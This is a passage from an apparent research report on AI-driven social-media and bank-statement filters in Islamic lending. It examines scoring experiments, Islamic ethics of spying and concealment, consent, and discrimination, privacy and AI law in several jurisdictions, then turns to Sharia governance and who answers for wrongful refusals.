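In the first experiment, 1,116 online participants played a game in groups of four. Each decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to put into a shared pot, which was tripled and divided equally. Contributions fell by 1.83 (apparently cents) when players could see each other's scores. People with high scores gave less, and everyone gave less to groups with low scores. The people in this comparison always played without scores first, so some of the drop could be fatigue, but a comparison between separate groups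 gave similar results.

In the second experiment, 773 students played a trust game. A sender with ten credits chose how many to pass to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some. Senders passed on slightly less when they saw scores, by 0.17 credits on average. Partners returned about 0.38 credits more for each step up in the sender's score, even when senders had passed on the same amount.

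In the third, 557 students rated players after seeing their scores and how much each had contributed in an earlier game. Genevsky describes the resulting biases as resistant to contrary evidence. That seems too strong, because the C label weakened the effect of good behaviour but didn't cancel it. The published estimates imply that contributing the maximum instead of nothing raised a C player's trustworthiness rating by more than two points on a seven-point scale, and an A player's by about 0.8 points more than that.

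None of these experiments is much like applying for a loan. The players divided small sums with strangers and saw one another's scores, which a lender normally keeps private. The results would matter more if people learned who had failed, as they might in a small congregation with its own fund. If a lender scored people by their friends, they would also have a reason to ask who had failed.

### Spying, concealment and display

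Islamic ethics has its own objections to this kind of scrutiny, starting with the ban on tajassus, or spying. Quran 49:12 forbids it and tells believers to avoid much suspicion. In a hadith collected by Abu Dawud, Muhammad warns that someone who searches out people's faults will corrupt them or nearly do so. This warning is close to the theory of strategic classification, if corruption includes teaching people to pretend.

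Jurists allowed believers to act on wrongs that were plain to see. When people brought Muhammad's companion Ibn Mas'ud a man whose beard was said to be dripping with wine, he replied that spying was forbidden but that they would act on whatever became apparent. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, wrote in his *Revival of the Religious Sciences* that someone who wants to correct wrongdoing may not listen at a door for music, sniff for wine or question the neighbours.

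A public photograph of a roulette table is arguably apparent in this sense. But software that searches 200 posts for sins is more like the man sniffing at the door. Al-Ghazali's rule also doesn't seem to allow a lender to search for forbidden interest in a statement that Amina supplied to prove her income.

The tradition does permit some enquiries. When a woman named Fatima bint Qays asked Muhammad about two suitors, he told her that one was poor and the other was harsh with women. The 13th-century jurist al-Nawawi wrote that people may mention someone's faults when advising on a marriage, a business partnership or the safekeeping of property. By this reasoning, a lender can justify asking whether a person repays debts, but has much less reason to ask whether a van buyer drank wine at a wedding.

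The second objection is based on sitr, the concealing of faults. According to a well-known hadith, God will conceal the faults of anyone who conceals a Muslim's faults. According to another, in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, all of Muhammad's community will be pardoned except those who publicise their sins, such as a man who sins at night and tells people about it in the morning, although God had kept it hidden. By this standard, a repentant gambler who deletes his old casino photographs is doing the right thing, even though the deletion would count as manipulation under the standard model of strategic classification.

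Al-Nawawi thought sitr applied mainly to people who were not notorious for wrongdoing, and it doesn't excuse fraud. In another hadith, Muhammad put his hand into a heap of grain, found it wet underneath, and rebuked the seller for hiding this from buyers. An applicant may keep quiet about an old sin, but shouldn't hide a debt that affects whether he can repay.

The third objection concerns riya, performing religious acts to be seen. The Qur'an condemns people who pray for show (107:4–6), and says that giving charity openly is good but giving it to the poor in secret is better (2:271). Amina gave her £18 to the food bank in cash, which leaves no trace. If a lender counted piety in an applicant's favour, as Katterbauer and Moschetta's model did with zakat, posting a receipt online would have helped her application.

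A man who gives up betting to get a van has still given up betting, and his family is better off. That is a good argument for measures that change conduct, but it doesn't support a filter that people can pass by posting photographs of a mosque.

### Whether consent answers the objections

SocialCredit+'s chatbot would ask applicants to agree to the search of their posts. Their permission matters, since looking through someone's papers at their invitation is hardly spying. If Yusuf could buy the same van on the same terms from another Islamic bank that doesn't read posts, but chose this one anyway, he would have little to complain about.

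But suppose that no other lender he can reach avoids interest. He then has to allow the search, take a loan that he believes is sinful, or go without the van he needs for work. If he agrees, this shows only that the van is worth more to him than his privacy. People hand over their wallets to robbers for a similar reason, and though a bank that sets conditions is not a robber, the agreement alone can't show that the conditions are fair. (Whether the law would accept it is a separate question.)

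Making disclosure optional may not solve this. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that when people with good records reveal them, others have to follow to avoid looking bad. Take five applicants whose posts would earn them scores of 700, 650, 600, 550 and 500, and a lender that gives anyone who declines the average for those who decline. It works like this:

1. If everyone declines, each gets 600. The first two can do better by disclosing, so they do.
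2. The average of the remaining three is 550, so the applicant with 600 discloses.
3. The average of the last two is 525, so the applicant with 550 discloses.
4. Only the applicant with 500 is left, and the lender can work out that score without seeing a single post.

Everyone could decline, but declining revealed as much as agreeing did. To prevent this, the lender would have to score people who decline as if it had never asked, even when their refusal seems informative.

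Applicants also have to understand what they are agreeing to. Cooper notes in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel* that privacy scholars have long regarded consent based on privacy notices as a fiction, because the practices are so complex and uncertain. An online field experiment in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) supports part of this. It found that uncertainty about the risks explains why people who say they value privacy give their data away. Yusuf might agree to share his posts without realising that software could mistake a charity evening for gambling.

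A clearer form could fix some of these problems, but it would still conflict with the hadith about people who publicise their sins. If a believer should not reveal a sin that God has kept hidden, an Islamic bank should not require her to reveal it to buy a car.

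## What discrimination, privacy and AI law allow

A bank might refuse to sell Yusuf his van because its software found the roulette photograph, and refuse Amina her car because her statement shows £18 of interest. No court in the places covered below appears to have ruled on a filter like this, so the best guides are the statutes, what regulators have written, and judgments in other kinds of dispute, including one about a nursery teacher and one about a cake.

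### Religious discrimination in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars creditors from discriminating on the basis of religion in any aspect of a credit transaction (Department of Justice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The Act defines credit to include buying property and paying later, so it should cover murabaha as well as loans.

In January 2022 the federal consumer regulator, the CFPB, published *It's illegal to penalize borrowers for being religious*. The article says a lender breaks the law if it penalises someone for not practising a certain religion. CFPB examiners had found lenders asking small businesses about their religious affiliation and rejecting religious institutions that did not answer the questionnaire. The article was never binding, and the agency has since archived it.

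The bank could answer that it refuses Muslims who gamble and accepts atheists who don't, so the applicant's religion plays no part. Yusuf could reply that the bank refused him for breaking a rule of its own religion. American employment cases support him. The Employer Handbook's *An employer that supposedly instructed employees to pray away COVID-19* describes courts protecting workers who were punished for not conforming to their employer's faith. Proskauer's *Noyes v. Kelly Services, 2007 WL 1531824 (9th Cir. 2007)* summarises a case in which an appeals court revived the claim of a woman whose supervisor had promoted a fellow member of his small religious group instead of her. Judges often use employment law to interpret ECOA, but it is unclear whether they would extend these cases to a borrower's gambling.

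Both claims would depend largely on whether the bank's reason is financial or religious. If the bank would keep the penalty whatever its loan records showed, Yusuf has a plausible claim of intended discrimination. Amina's claim looks stronger, because the bank would struggle to find a credit reason for refusing a saver.

The law also limits how lenders collect the evidence. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits creditors from inquiring about the religion of an applicant "or any other person" in connection with a credit transaction. This would cover the friends whose pages SocialCredit+ would examine. It is unclear whether software "inquires" when it reads a public page, but the Department of Justice's *Religious Discrimination in Lending* describes a settlement with Fidelity Federal Bank over allegations that included collecting data on applicants' religious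 affiliation.

### The federal rule on indirect effects

Discrimination can also be indirect, such as when a lender applies the same rule to everyone but it disadvantages one religious group more than others. American lawyers call this disparate impact.

From 1977 the regulation that implements ECOA recognised such claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the old test. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. In the earlier example, where a veto on gambling meant non-Muslims were accepted at 0.63 times the rate of Muslims, the bank would have had to explain why it needed the veto when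 it could have counted betting as an expense.

The CFPB removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026 and now holds that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. The new rule still covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as stand-ins for religion, intending to favour or disfavour people. A bank that chose a gambling flag to keep non-Muslims out would therefore still break the rule. A bank that discovered the gap afterwards and kept the flag probably would not, though an applicant might cite that decision as evidence of intent.

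Large gaps between groups can arise without anyone intending them, and a more accurate model can widen them. In Alcarva's study, switching from the standard model to a neural network lowered the disadvantaged group's acceptance ratio from 0.67 to 0.58.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule, which stays in force unless a court sets it aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed the other suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

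Fifty years of consistent interpretation support the plaintiffs. But since 2024 courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, which weakens both the CFPB's old reading and its new one. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the justices may well side with the agency. Other enforcers have also pulled back. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August.

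The Fair Housing Act also protects home buyers. It bans religious discrimination in mortgages, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it covers indirect effects. Amina wants a car, so she would need to rely on a state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that indirect effects may be unlawful there.

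### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 applies to businesses that serve the public, including lenders. Taylor Wessing's *Gan Menachem Hendon Limited v De Groen UKEAT/0059/18* (2019) explains that the Act protects people with any religion or belief and people with none. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of religion or belief, and a lender can't defend it by showing that it had a good reason. Indirect discrimination means applying a general rule that puts people of one religion or belief at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

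Yusuf's direct claim would probably fail, because British judges have taken nearly the opposite view to the American employment courts. A strictly Orthodox Jewish nursery in London dismissed a teacher, Zelda De Groen, after parents learned that she lived with her boyfriend and she refused to tell her managers that she had stopped. A tribunal found religious discrimination. In Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Gan Menachem Hendon Ltd v Ms Zelda De Groen*, the appeal judge overturned that finding, because an employer acting on its own beliefs is not thereby discriminating on the ground of its employee's. (De Groen kept her findings of sex discrimination and harassment.)

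The judge relied on a 2018 Supreme Court case about bakers who refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The court held that they objected to the message, not the customer. By the same reasoning, if a bank's own beliefs lead it to refuse every gambler, it is not refusing Yusuf because of his beliefs.

However, if the bank cleared a flag for a Muslim who said he had repented but not for a Christian who said the same, the Christian would have a much better claim of direct discrimination. Employment Buddy's *No discrimination at strictly religious nursery* quotes Lady Hale, who gave the judgment in the bakery case, contrasting that case with people being refused "jobs, accommodation or business simply because of their religious faith".

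An indirect claim is more promising. De Groen lost hers partly because, as Stevens & Bolton explain, the nursery's treatment of her was not a general practice, but a rule written into software plainly is one. Yusuf would have to show that the rule puts people of his religion or belief at a particular disadvantage and that it disadvantaged him. Amina might define her group as Muslims who accept the al-Azhar opinion on savings, since the appeal judge was willing to consider the position of Jews who shared De Groen's view of cohabitation.

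The bank would then have to justify the filter. Offering savers a religiously acceptable investment is very likely a legitimate aim. It would be harder to show that the filter is proportionate, because other Islamic banks pursue the same aim by controlling the contract and what they finance. Refusing someone over a £2 raffle ticket seems close to indefensible. A limit on lending to someone who bets a third of his income would be easy to defend without mentioning religion.

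### Exceptions for religious bodies

The mosque fund that lends its congregation's own money has more freedom. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* (2010) describe an exception for organisations that exist to practise, advance or teach a religion, or to let its followers receive benefits connected with it. These organisations may restrict membership and services by religion if the restriction follows from their purpose or avoids offending the religion's followers. Organisations whose main purpose is commercial can't use the exception, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bank, even one with devout directors. The exception doesn't cover race either, so the fund could not favour Pakistani Muslims over Somali ones.

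The American exception, in the text of ECOA published by GPO (2011), lets a creditor refuse credit under an assistance programme that a non-profit organisation runs for its members, if the refusal follows from the programme. The mosque fund could therefore turn away outsiders. It could probably also turn away a member who gambles if its written rules excluded gamblers, although the statute does not mention conduct.

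ECOA also lets profit-making lenders run special programmes for people with unmet needs. The 2026 rule makes this very difficult. According to NCLC, the lender must now have evidence that, without the programme, each participant would be unable to get credit because of the characteristic the programme is based on. An Islamic bank would struggle to show that, because ordinary lenders are willing to lend to observant Muslims, who decline the loans for religious reasons.

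A family-owned Islamic lender might instead invoke the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits how much federal law may burden religious practice. The Supreme Court applied it to closely held companies in 2014. Courts disagree about whether it can be used against a private person such as Yusuf, or only against the government.

### When data reveal religion

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data that reveal religious beliefs, with a short list of exceptions. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU. A form that asks for an applicant's religion clearly collects such data, but it is less obvious that a filter that searches for gambling does.

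The EU's Court of Justice reads the ban broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of a person's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation, which has the same protection as religion. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch without being able to separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the ban.

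The software labels the photograph of a roulette table "non-halal" and records how far Yusuf complies with Islamic law, which looks like a judgement on his religious life, even if a mistaken one. The bank could rightly argue that the photograph alone reveals nothing about his religion, since some Muslims gamble and plenty of atheists don't. But British guidance from the Information Commissioner treats even an uncertain inference about religion as specially protected if an organisation uses it to treat someone differently.

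The bigger problem is that the other material the bank would read could reveal an applicant's religion. Two hundred posts are likely to include an Eid greeting or a christening, and two years of statements may include a zakat payment. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, gives donations to churches as an example of payments that can reveal beliefs. Any lender that reads bank statements faces this problem to some degree, but can reduce it by having software extract only income, regular bills and total gambling spending, and discard the rest.

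One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the court required that the person had deliberately chosen, for instance through privacy settings, to show the material to an unlimited number of people. A photograph that Yusuf made public himself might qualify, but one that a friend posted of him would not. Another exception lets non-profit religious bodies handle data about their members, which would help the mosque fund but not a bank.

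### What counts as consent

The bank could also rely on consent. Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for religious data it has to be explicit. People must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

SocialCredit+'s chatbot could meet some of these conditions by explaining clearly that software will search Yusuf's posts for forbidden conduct. A general agreement to "a credit check" would not be specific enough. It is less clear whether he is free to refuse. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is invalid if the person has no genuine choice or would suffer for refusing. Under its text, courts must look closely at contracts that depend on consent to processing the contract doesn't require. A bank doesn't need to see anyone's posts to sell a van, and other Islamic banks manage with payslips and bank statements.

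The Court of Justice held in the Meta case that even a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its users must be able to refuse a particular use of their data without giving up the whole service. An Islamic bank could comply by letting Yusuf choose to be assessed from his statements alone, on the same terms. If it is the only Islamic lender he can reach, it would be unwise for the bank to rely on his consent without offering that choice.

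His agreement can't cover his friends. If their pages reveal their beliefs, the bank needs an exception for each of them, and asking every friend to agree would be impractical.

### The European limit on credit checks

For most consumer credit in the EU, a newer law makes consent largely irrelevant. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. The European Parliament's summary lists two limits relevant to SocialCredit+: a creditworthiness check may not include specially protected data, such as data revealing religion, and social networks do not count as an external source of information. The directive's article on these checks makes no exception for consent.

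The directive also requires national law to stop lenders from setting discriminatory conditions for credit, including on grounds of religion. It treats deferred payment as credit, so it should cover a murabaha sale paid in instalments.

A lender would have a weak argument if it claimed that the applicant supplied the posts himself, so the social network was not the source. According to the passage quoted in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the information must concern income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A photograph of a roulette wheel barely counts as financial information, but betting payments on a statement do count, and the lender may still consider them.

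The directive protects people who borrow for private purposes. It would cover Amina, who wants a family car, if she lived in Dublin. If Yusuf bought the van for his own delivery business, the directive would not cover him, and he would have to rely on the GDPR and the AI Act. Mortgages fall under a separate directive.

### Which AI Act duties apply

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. This would cover software used to assess Yusuf, a self-employed driver. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date.

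| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The postponed duties include checking the quality of training data, keeping records, arranging human oversight and, for lenders, assessing the effect on fundamental rights before first use. In that assessment, a bank would have to write down which groups its filter is likely to exclude. Until these duties apply, the AI Act does not require an EU lender to do this before introducing a filter, though the GDPR would very likely require a data protection assessment.

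The amendments to the EU AI Act may help lenders find discrimination. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they extend the legal basis for using protected data to detect bias. A lender that isn't allowed to record applicants' religion can't easily check whether it refuses people of one religion more often than people of another.

### Whether the filter is banned social scoring

The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. It applies to companies as well as governments. The resulting score must also lead to at least one of two things:

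1. Bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
2. Bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The bank has a reasonable defence if it uses bank statements. Betting payments are financial data, the loan is a financial decision, and the Lloyds study links heavy gambling to missed mortgage payments. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, the ban doesn't cover ordinary credit scores that rest on relevant financial circumstances and comply with consumer law. The bank could also argue that one photograph records a single evening, not behaviour over a period of time.

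Most of this defence fails for social media. The software would read years of posts rather than just one post. The bank is using a photograph from a night out to decide whether to finance a van. Nobody has shown that such photographs predict default. Even if they did, refusing someone outright over a charity evening with toy money would be hard to call proportionate.

Unlike an ordinary lender, an Islamic bank could argue, though not convincingly, that its customers' religious conduct is a related context because it sells a religious product. The ban depends on where the data came from, and a roulette table is not a religious setting. The product does not depend on the buyer's conduct either, since murabaha is lawful whoever the buyer is.

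So the ban would probably cover a veto based on social media, but not a modest deduction for heavy betting shown on a bank statement. Amina's £18 is the hardest case. It is financial information used for a financial decision, and a court might not regard keeping a savings account as "social behaviour". If it did, the bank could offer little justification. The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious lender would not want to test the question in court.

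### Countries with large Islamic finance sectors

Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act treats religious beliefs and alleged offences as sensitive data, and normally requires explicit consent to process them. State and federal Sharia laws make gambling an offence for Muslims but not for others, so a gambling flag on a Muslim applicant could amount to a record of an alleged offence. But the Act exempts information that people have deliberately made public, which on its face would cover Yusuf's photograph.

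The Malaysian constitution restricts religious discrimination by the state, but it would not help an applicant much against a private bank, because the Federal Court held in 2005 that constitutional rights don't apply between private parties. The central bank's Shariah Advisory Council has more power than any religious body in Europe, since its rulings bind Islamic banks and the courts. If it ruled that Islamic banks must not finance gamblers, they would have to comply. The council's 2006 resolution on customers' deposits was more lenient.

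Indonesia's 2022 data law, by contrast, lists religion among ordinary personal data, alongside name and nationality, but gives special protection to personal financial data. Amina's bank statement would therefore get more protection there than her religion. Gambling is illegal for everyone in Indonesia, so a lender can object to it without mentioning Islam. The lender can't give the same reason for objecting to interest, which conventional Indonesian banks routinely pay.

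Saudi Arabia's data law classifies religious belief as sensitive data, and its regulations require explicit consent for sensitive data, credit data and fully automated decisions. A company may not make consent a condition of a service unless the service is directly related to the processing. Yusuf could argue that reading posts is not directly related to selling vans. The bank would reply that assessing him is part of the sale, and the wording could support either argument. The kingdom's Basic Law provides for equality in accordance with Sharia, so a person refused under a Sharia rule would have little basis for a constitutional challenge.

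The United Arab Emirates has the strictest discrimination law of the four, at least on paper. A 2023 decree defines discrimination to include exclusion based on religion or sect, and makes it a crime. The decree mainly targets hate speech and extremism, and there is no sign that prosecutors have used it against a lender. The country's 2021 data law protects data about religious beliefs but does not cover banking and credit data that have their own legislation. The state has licensed a national lottery since 2024, so a bank could refuse someone for buying a ticket that the government allows.

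None of the four has a ban like the EU's on using social network data in credit checks, and policy elsewhere is often more permissive. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Alternative Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) surveyed 32 developing and emerging economies in 2023, including Egypt, Jordan and Bangladesh. Only five had a framework for credit bureaus' use of alternative data, while twelve allowed it as a supplement to ordinary credit checks. The alliance, a network of central banks and other regulators, recommends such data for small-business lending and gives social media as one example.

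## Who answers for the interpretation, and how an applicant can contest it

Suppose a bank refuses to sell Yusuf his van because of the roulette photograph, which comes from a charity evening with toy money. His score was 630, the flag cost him 50 points, and the bank requires 600. At least five groups of people had a hand in this:

1. The bank's Sharia board ruled that gambling is forbidden, which hardly any Muslim scholar would dispute.
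2. Compliance staff turned the ruling into an instruction for the software, "flag evidence of casino visits". That is broader than the ruling, since some people go to casinos only to eat or see a show.
3. The software supplier built the image model and decided how confident it had to be before it labelled a picture "casino".
4. The bank's credit managers set the deduction at 50 points and decided that nobody needed to look at flagged applications.
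5. The regulator never asked about the filter, because none of its rules told it to.

The scholars can truthfully say that they never mentioned casinos, the supplier that the picture does show a roulette table, and the managers that they relied on both. The compliance staff and the credit managers probably made the worst mistakes. Any image software will mislabel some pictures, but a short phone call to Yusuf would have cleared this one up. The scholars ruled on gambling, but nobody on the list ruled that the bank may not sell a van to a gambler. The bank's staff added that penalty themselves.

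### What Sharia boards and auditors must do

Under the 2025 standard from the IFSB, a bank's directors are ultimately responsible for its Sharia governance, and the Sharia board's rulings bind the bank. Business staff must follow the rulings, compliance and risk staff monitor whether they do, and internal Sharia auditors check that the whole arrangement works. The auditors must be independent of the other two groups, so the person who wrote "flag evidence of casino visits" could not also audit it.

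Under the IFSB standard, a bank keeps full responsibility for Sharia compliance when it outsources work. It must vet the supplier, write the Sharia requirements into the contract and keep monitoring the results. It must also document how it obtained each ruling and disclose the reasoning, which makes it harder to choose a scholar for a convenient ruling. The IFSB recommends that supervisors implement the standard by January 2027, but it binds a bank only if the national regulator adopts it.

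AAOIFI has rewritten much of its guidance on the same subject. AAOIFI (2024) approved five governance standards covering matters such as how a bank appoints its Sharia board and how the board reports. A companion standard from AAOIFI (2024) sets out how an institution should reach a Sharia decision and who does what, with examples of psychological tendencies that can affect the people deciding. AAOIFI's *Issued Standards* lists separate standards for central Sharia boards and internal Sharia audit, and AAOIFI (2025) added one on auditing compliance with Sharia.

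### National councils in Malaysia and Indonesia

In Malaysia, each Islamic bank has its own Shariah committee. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance Framework* (2010) makes the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council the top authority, above these committees. Its replacement, *Shariah Governance* (2019), makes each committee accountable for the quality, accuracy and soundness of its decisions, and the committee stays fully accountable when it delegates them. If Yusuf's bank were Malaysian and its committee had let a compliance officer decide what counts as gambling, the committee would still have to answer for the instruction about casino visits.

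The same document comes closest to a rule on religious filters. A committee may restrict the bank's business more tightly than the council's rulings require, but the bank must then record the justification, ask its directors for their views and notify the central bank immediately. If the council has not ruled on the matter, the bank must ask it for a ruling. A Malaysian bank that wanted to turn away gamblers on religious grounds would therefore probably have to tell the central bank or the council. It could avoid this by calling the deduction an ordinary credit rule, but it would then need loan records to support it.

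Malaysian banks should also be able to name the manager responsible. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia issues policy document on responsibility mapping* (2024) describes a rule, effective from January 2026, that requires banks, including Islamic banks, to make a member of senior management responsible for each function.

Indonesia separates the religious and regulatory roles. The National Sharia Council, part of the country's main clerical body, issues fatwas on finance, and the financial regulator, OJK, writes them into binding rules. Each Islamic bank has a Sharia supervisory board that checks its compliance with the fatwas. A 2024 OJK regulation also requires Sharia compliance, risk management and internal audit functions. A bank's Sharia board could correct code that misapplies a fatwa, but it couldn't replace the fatwa.

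### Why a refusal escapes the audit

These Sharia governance rules don't specifically address automated decisions about customers. The IFSB standard lets supervisors ask which tools and data a bank uses for Sharia screening, but only for investments. IFSB (2026) has announced a draft that adds technology governance, but only for investment funds. A rule on credit filters would most likely appear in a planned standard for digital Islamic banks. In the summer, AAOIFI (2026) agreed in principle to publish a draft of that standard for comment. In the announcement, AAOIFI promises controls suited to these banks' business model but doesn't mention credit decisions.

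General rules on AI partly fill the gap. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes twelve draft practices from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The practices apply to all types of financial institution and give directors and senior managers a central role in deciding whether and how to adopt AI. A bank that followed them would test its image software more carefully but could still apply a ruling that no scholar had approved for that use.

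A more basic reason Sharia audit would miss Yusuf is that the IFSB defines non-compliance risk as the risk that an institution breaks Sharia in its own products and services. A sale that never happened contains no riba, and an auditor who samples fifty murabaha contracts won't see Yusuf's file because he doesn't have a contract.

The bank could fix this by telling its auditors to sample refusals as well. If the bank refused everyone the filter flagged, and the filter had the 36% precision of the earlier example, a competent auditor would notice that about 32 of every 50 refusals in the sample involved people who hadn't gambled.

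There is also a religious argument for doing so. Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli (2025), in *Bias Algoritma AI dalam Penilaian Kredit di Institusi Kewangan Islam*, argue that an unjust credit decision can violate Sharia, because the Qur'an demands justice and forbids oppression. A Sharia board that agreed could treat a wrongful refusal as a breach. But the paper also lists inadequate screening for forbidden elements as a harm of biased software, so a bank could cite it to support more filtering.

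### How S&P divides the work

Index providers have had longer to work out who decides what. *How Indexing Affects Shariah-Compliant Investing* (Orzano, Welling and Olazabal, 2023) describes how S&P Dow Jones Indices divides these decisions. A board of Islamic scholars defines and maintains the rules of the Sharia screen. S&P controls everything else, including which companies are in the underlying benchmark, their weights and how the index is maintained.

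In 2023 the Dow Jones Islamic indices excluded defence companies and the S&P Shariah indices allowed them, because scholars disagree about whether to exclude them. A manufacturer of military aircraft that objects to its exclusion from the Dow Jones index is therefore disputing the scholars' judgment. If it passes the S&P screen but thinks its weight in that index is too low, it should complain to the index company.

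A lender could divide responsibility in a similar way. Its scholars would decide what counts as gambling and whether gambling disqualifies a buyer, and its credit staff would decide how much evidence to require and how to predict default. This division would be harder to maintain than S&P's, because a photograph leaves much more to interpret than a debt ratio does. The credit staff would be responsible for the 50-point deduction if it came from loan records, but the scholars would be responsible if it expressed religious disapproval.

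The translation into code falls between the two. Yusuf's compliance staff probably thought they were just writing down what the scholars meant. The bank could show the scholars how the coded rule handles perhaps twenty test cases, such as a hospice raffle, a prize bond and a roulette table with toy money, then ask them to approve the coded rule as well as the ruling. Scholars can tell without reading code that the roulette table with toy money should not be flagged.

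### What scholars have written about algorithms and fatwas

Recent Islamic writers on AI mostly agree that people remain responsible for what software does. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, the council of jurists behind the 1985 ruling on bank interest, declared AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions. These include a lawful purpose, protection of private rights, honesty, proper documentation and transparency (*Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The academy left the question of legal personality for AI to a future study.

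Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues conclude in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* that software lacks *ahliyyah*, the capacity in Islamic law to hold rights and duties, so responsibility for what it does stays with a person or a legal entity such as a bank. Koutoub Moustapha Sano, secretary-general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, took a similar position in a speech in Doha, reported in the academy's *His Excellency the Secretary-General of the Academy Affirms the Importance of Directing* (2026). On fatwas, Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* allows software to organise references for a scholar but not to take over the mufti's authority.

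This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which of the five groups should answer to Yusuf. Commentators have paid more attention to a different problem. In Republika's *Ketika Algoritma Bertemu Fatwa* (2026) ("When the Algorithm Meets the Fatwa"), Mulya Effendi Siregar, who chairs the board of commissioners at the Indonesian Islamic bank BTPN Syariah, asks who protects Sharia compliance when an app approves financing within seconds and no board has examined the contract for hidden riba or gharar. His example is an approval that should perhaps have been a refusal, whereas Yusuf's complaint is that he was refused when he should have been approved.

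The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) calls for a higher authority, an "AI Fatwa Council" of scholars, technologists and ethicists. Such a council could usefully rule on whether a bank may search its customers' posts at all, but it could hardly hear individual appeals.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 262 (7/26) Shari‘ah Governance in Contemporary Islamic Financial Institutions* (2025) goes much further, directing the Sharia boards of all Islamic financial institutions to comply with the academy's resolutions. If they did, no board could accept the 2002 al-Azhar opinion, and Amina would have no one to ask for a different ruling on her £18 of interest. The academy can't enforce this by itself, and in Malaysia the national council has the final say by statute.

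### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has to tell an applicant within 30 days that it has refused credit. It must either give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and describe factors the lender actually considered, so "you did not reach the required score" is not enough. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice giving "gambling activity" as the reason might barely satisfy this rule, though "photograph on social media" would be more accurate and far more useful to Yusuf.

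The notice doesn't give him a right to an appeal or human review, but he may have more power against the supplier. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in reports that companies sell to lenders, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate. The Act's definition of a report covers information on a person's character, reputation and "mode of living", terms that fit a score for religious conduct fairly well. But the Act mainly concerns credit for personal use, so it would more clearly help someone buying a family car than someone buying a delivery van.

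### Human review and explanation in Europe

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as a refusal of credit. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses data that reveal religion. Britain has since relaxed the general restriction but kept the safeguards.

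In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this can cover companies that only supply scores. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but not how it weighted the data, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left with a lender that doesn't know how the score works and an agency that isn't responsible for the refusal.

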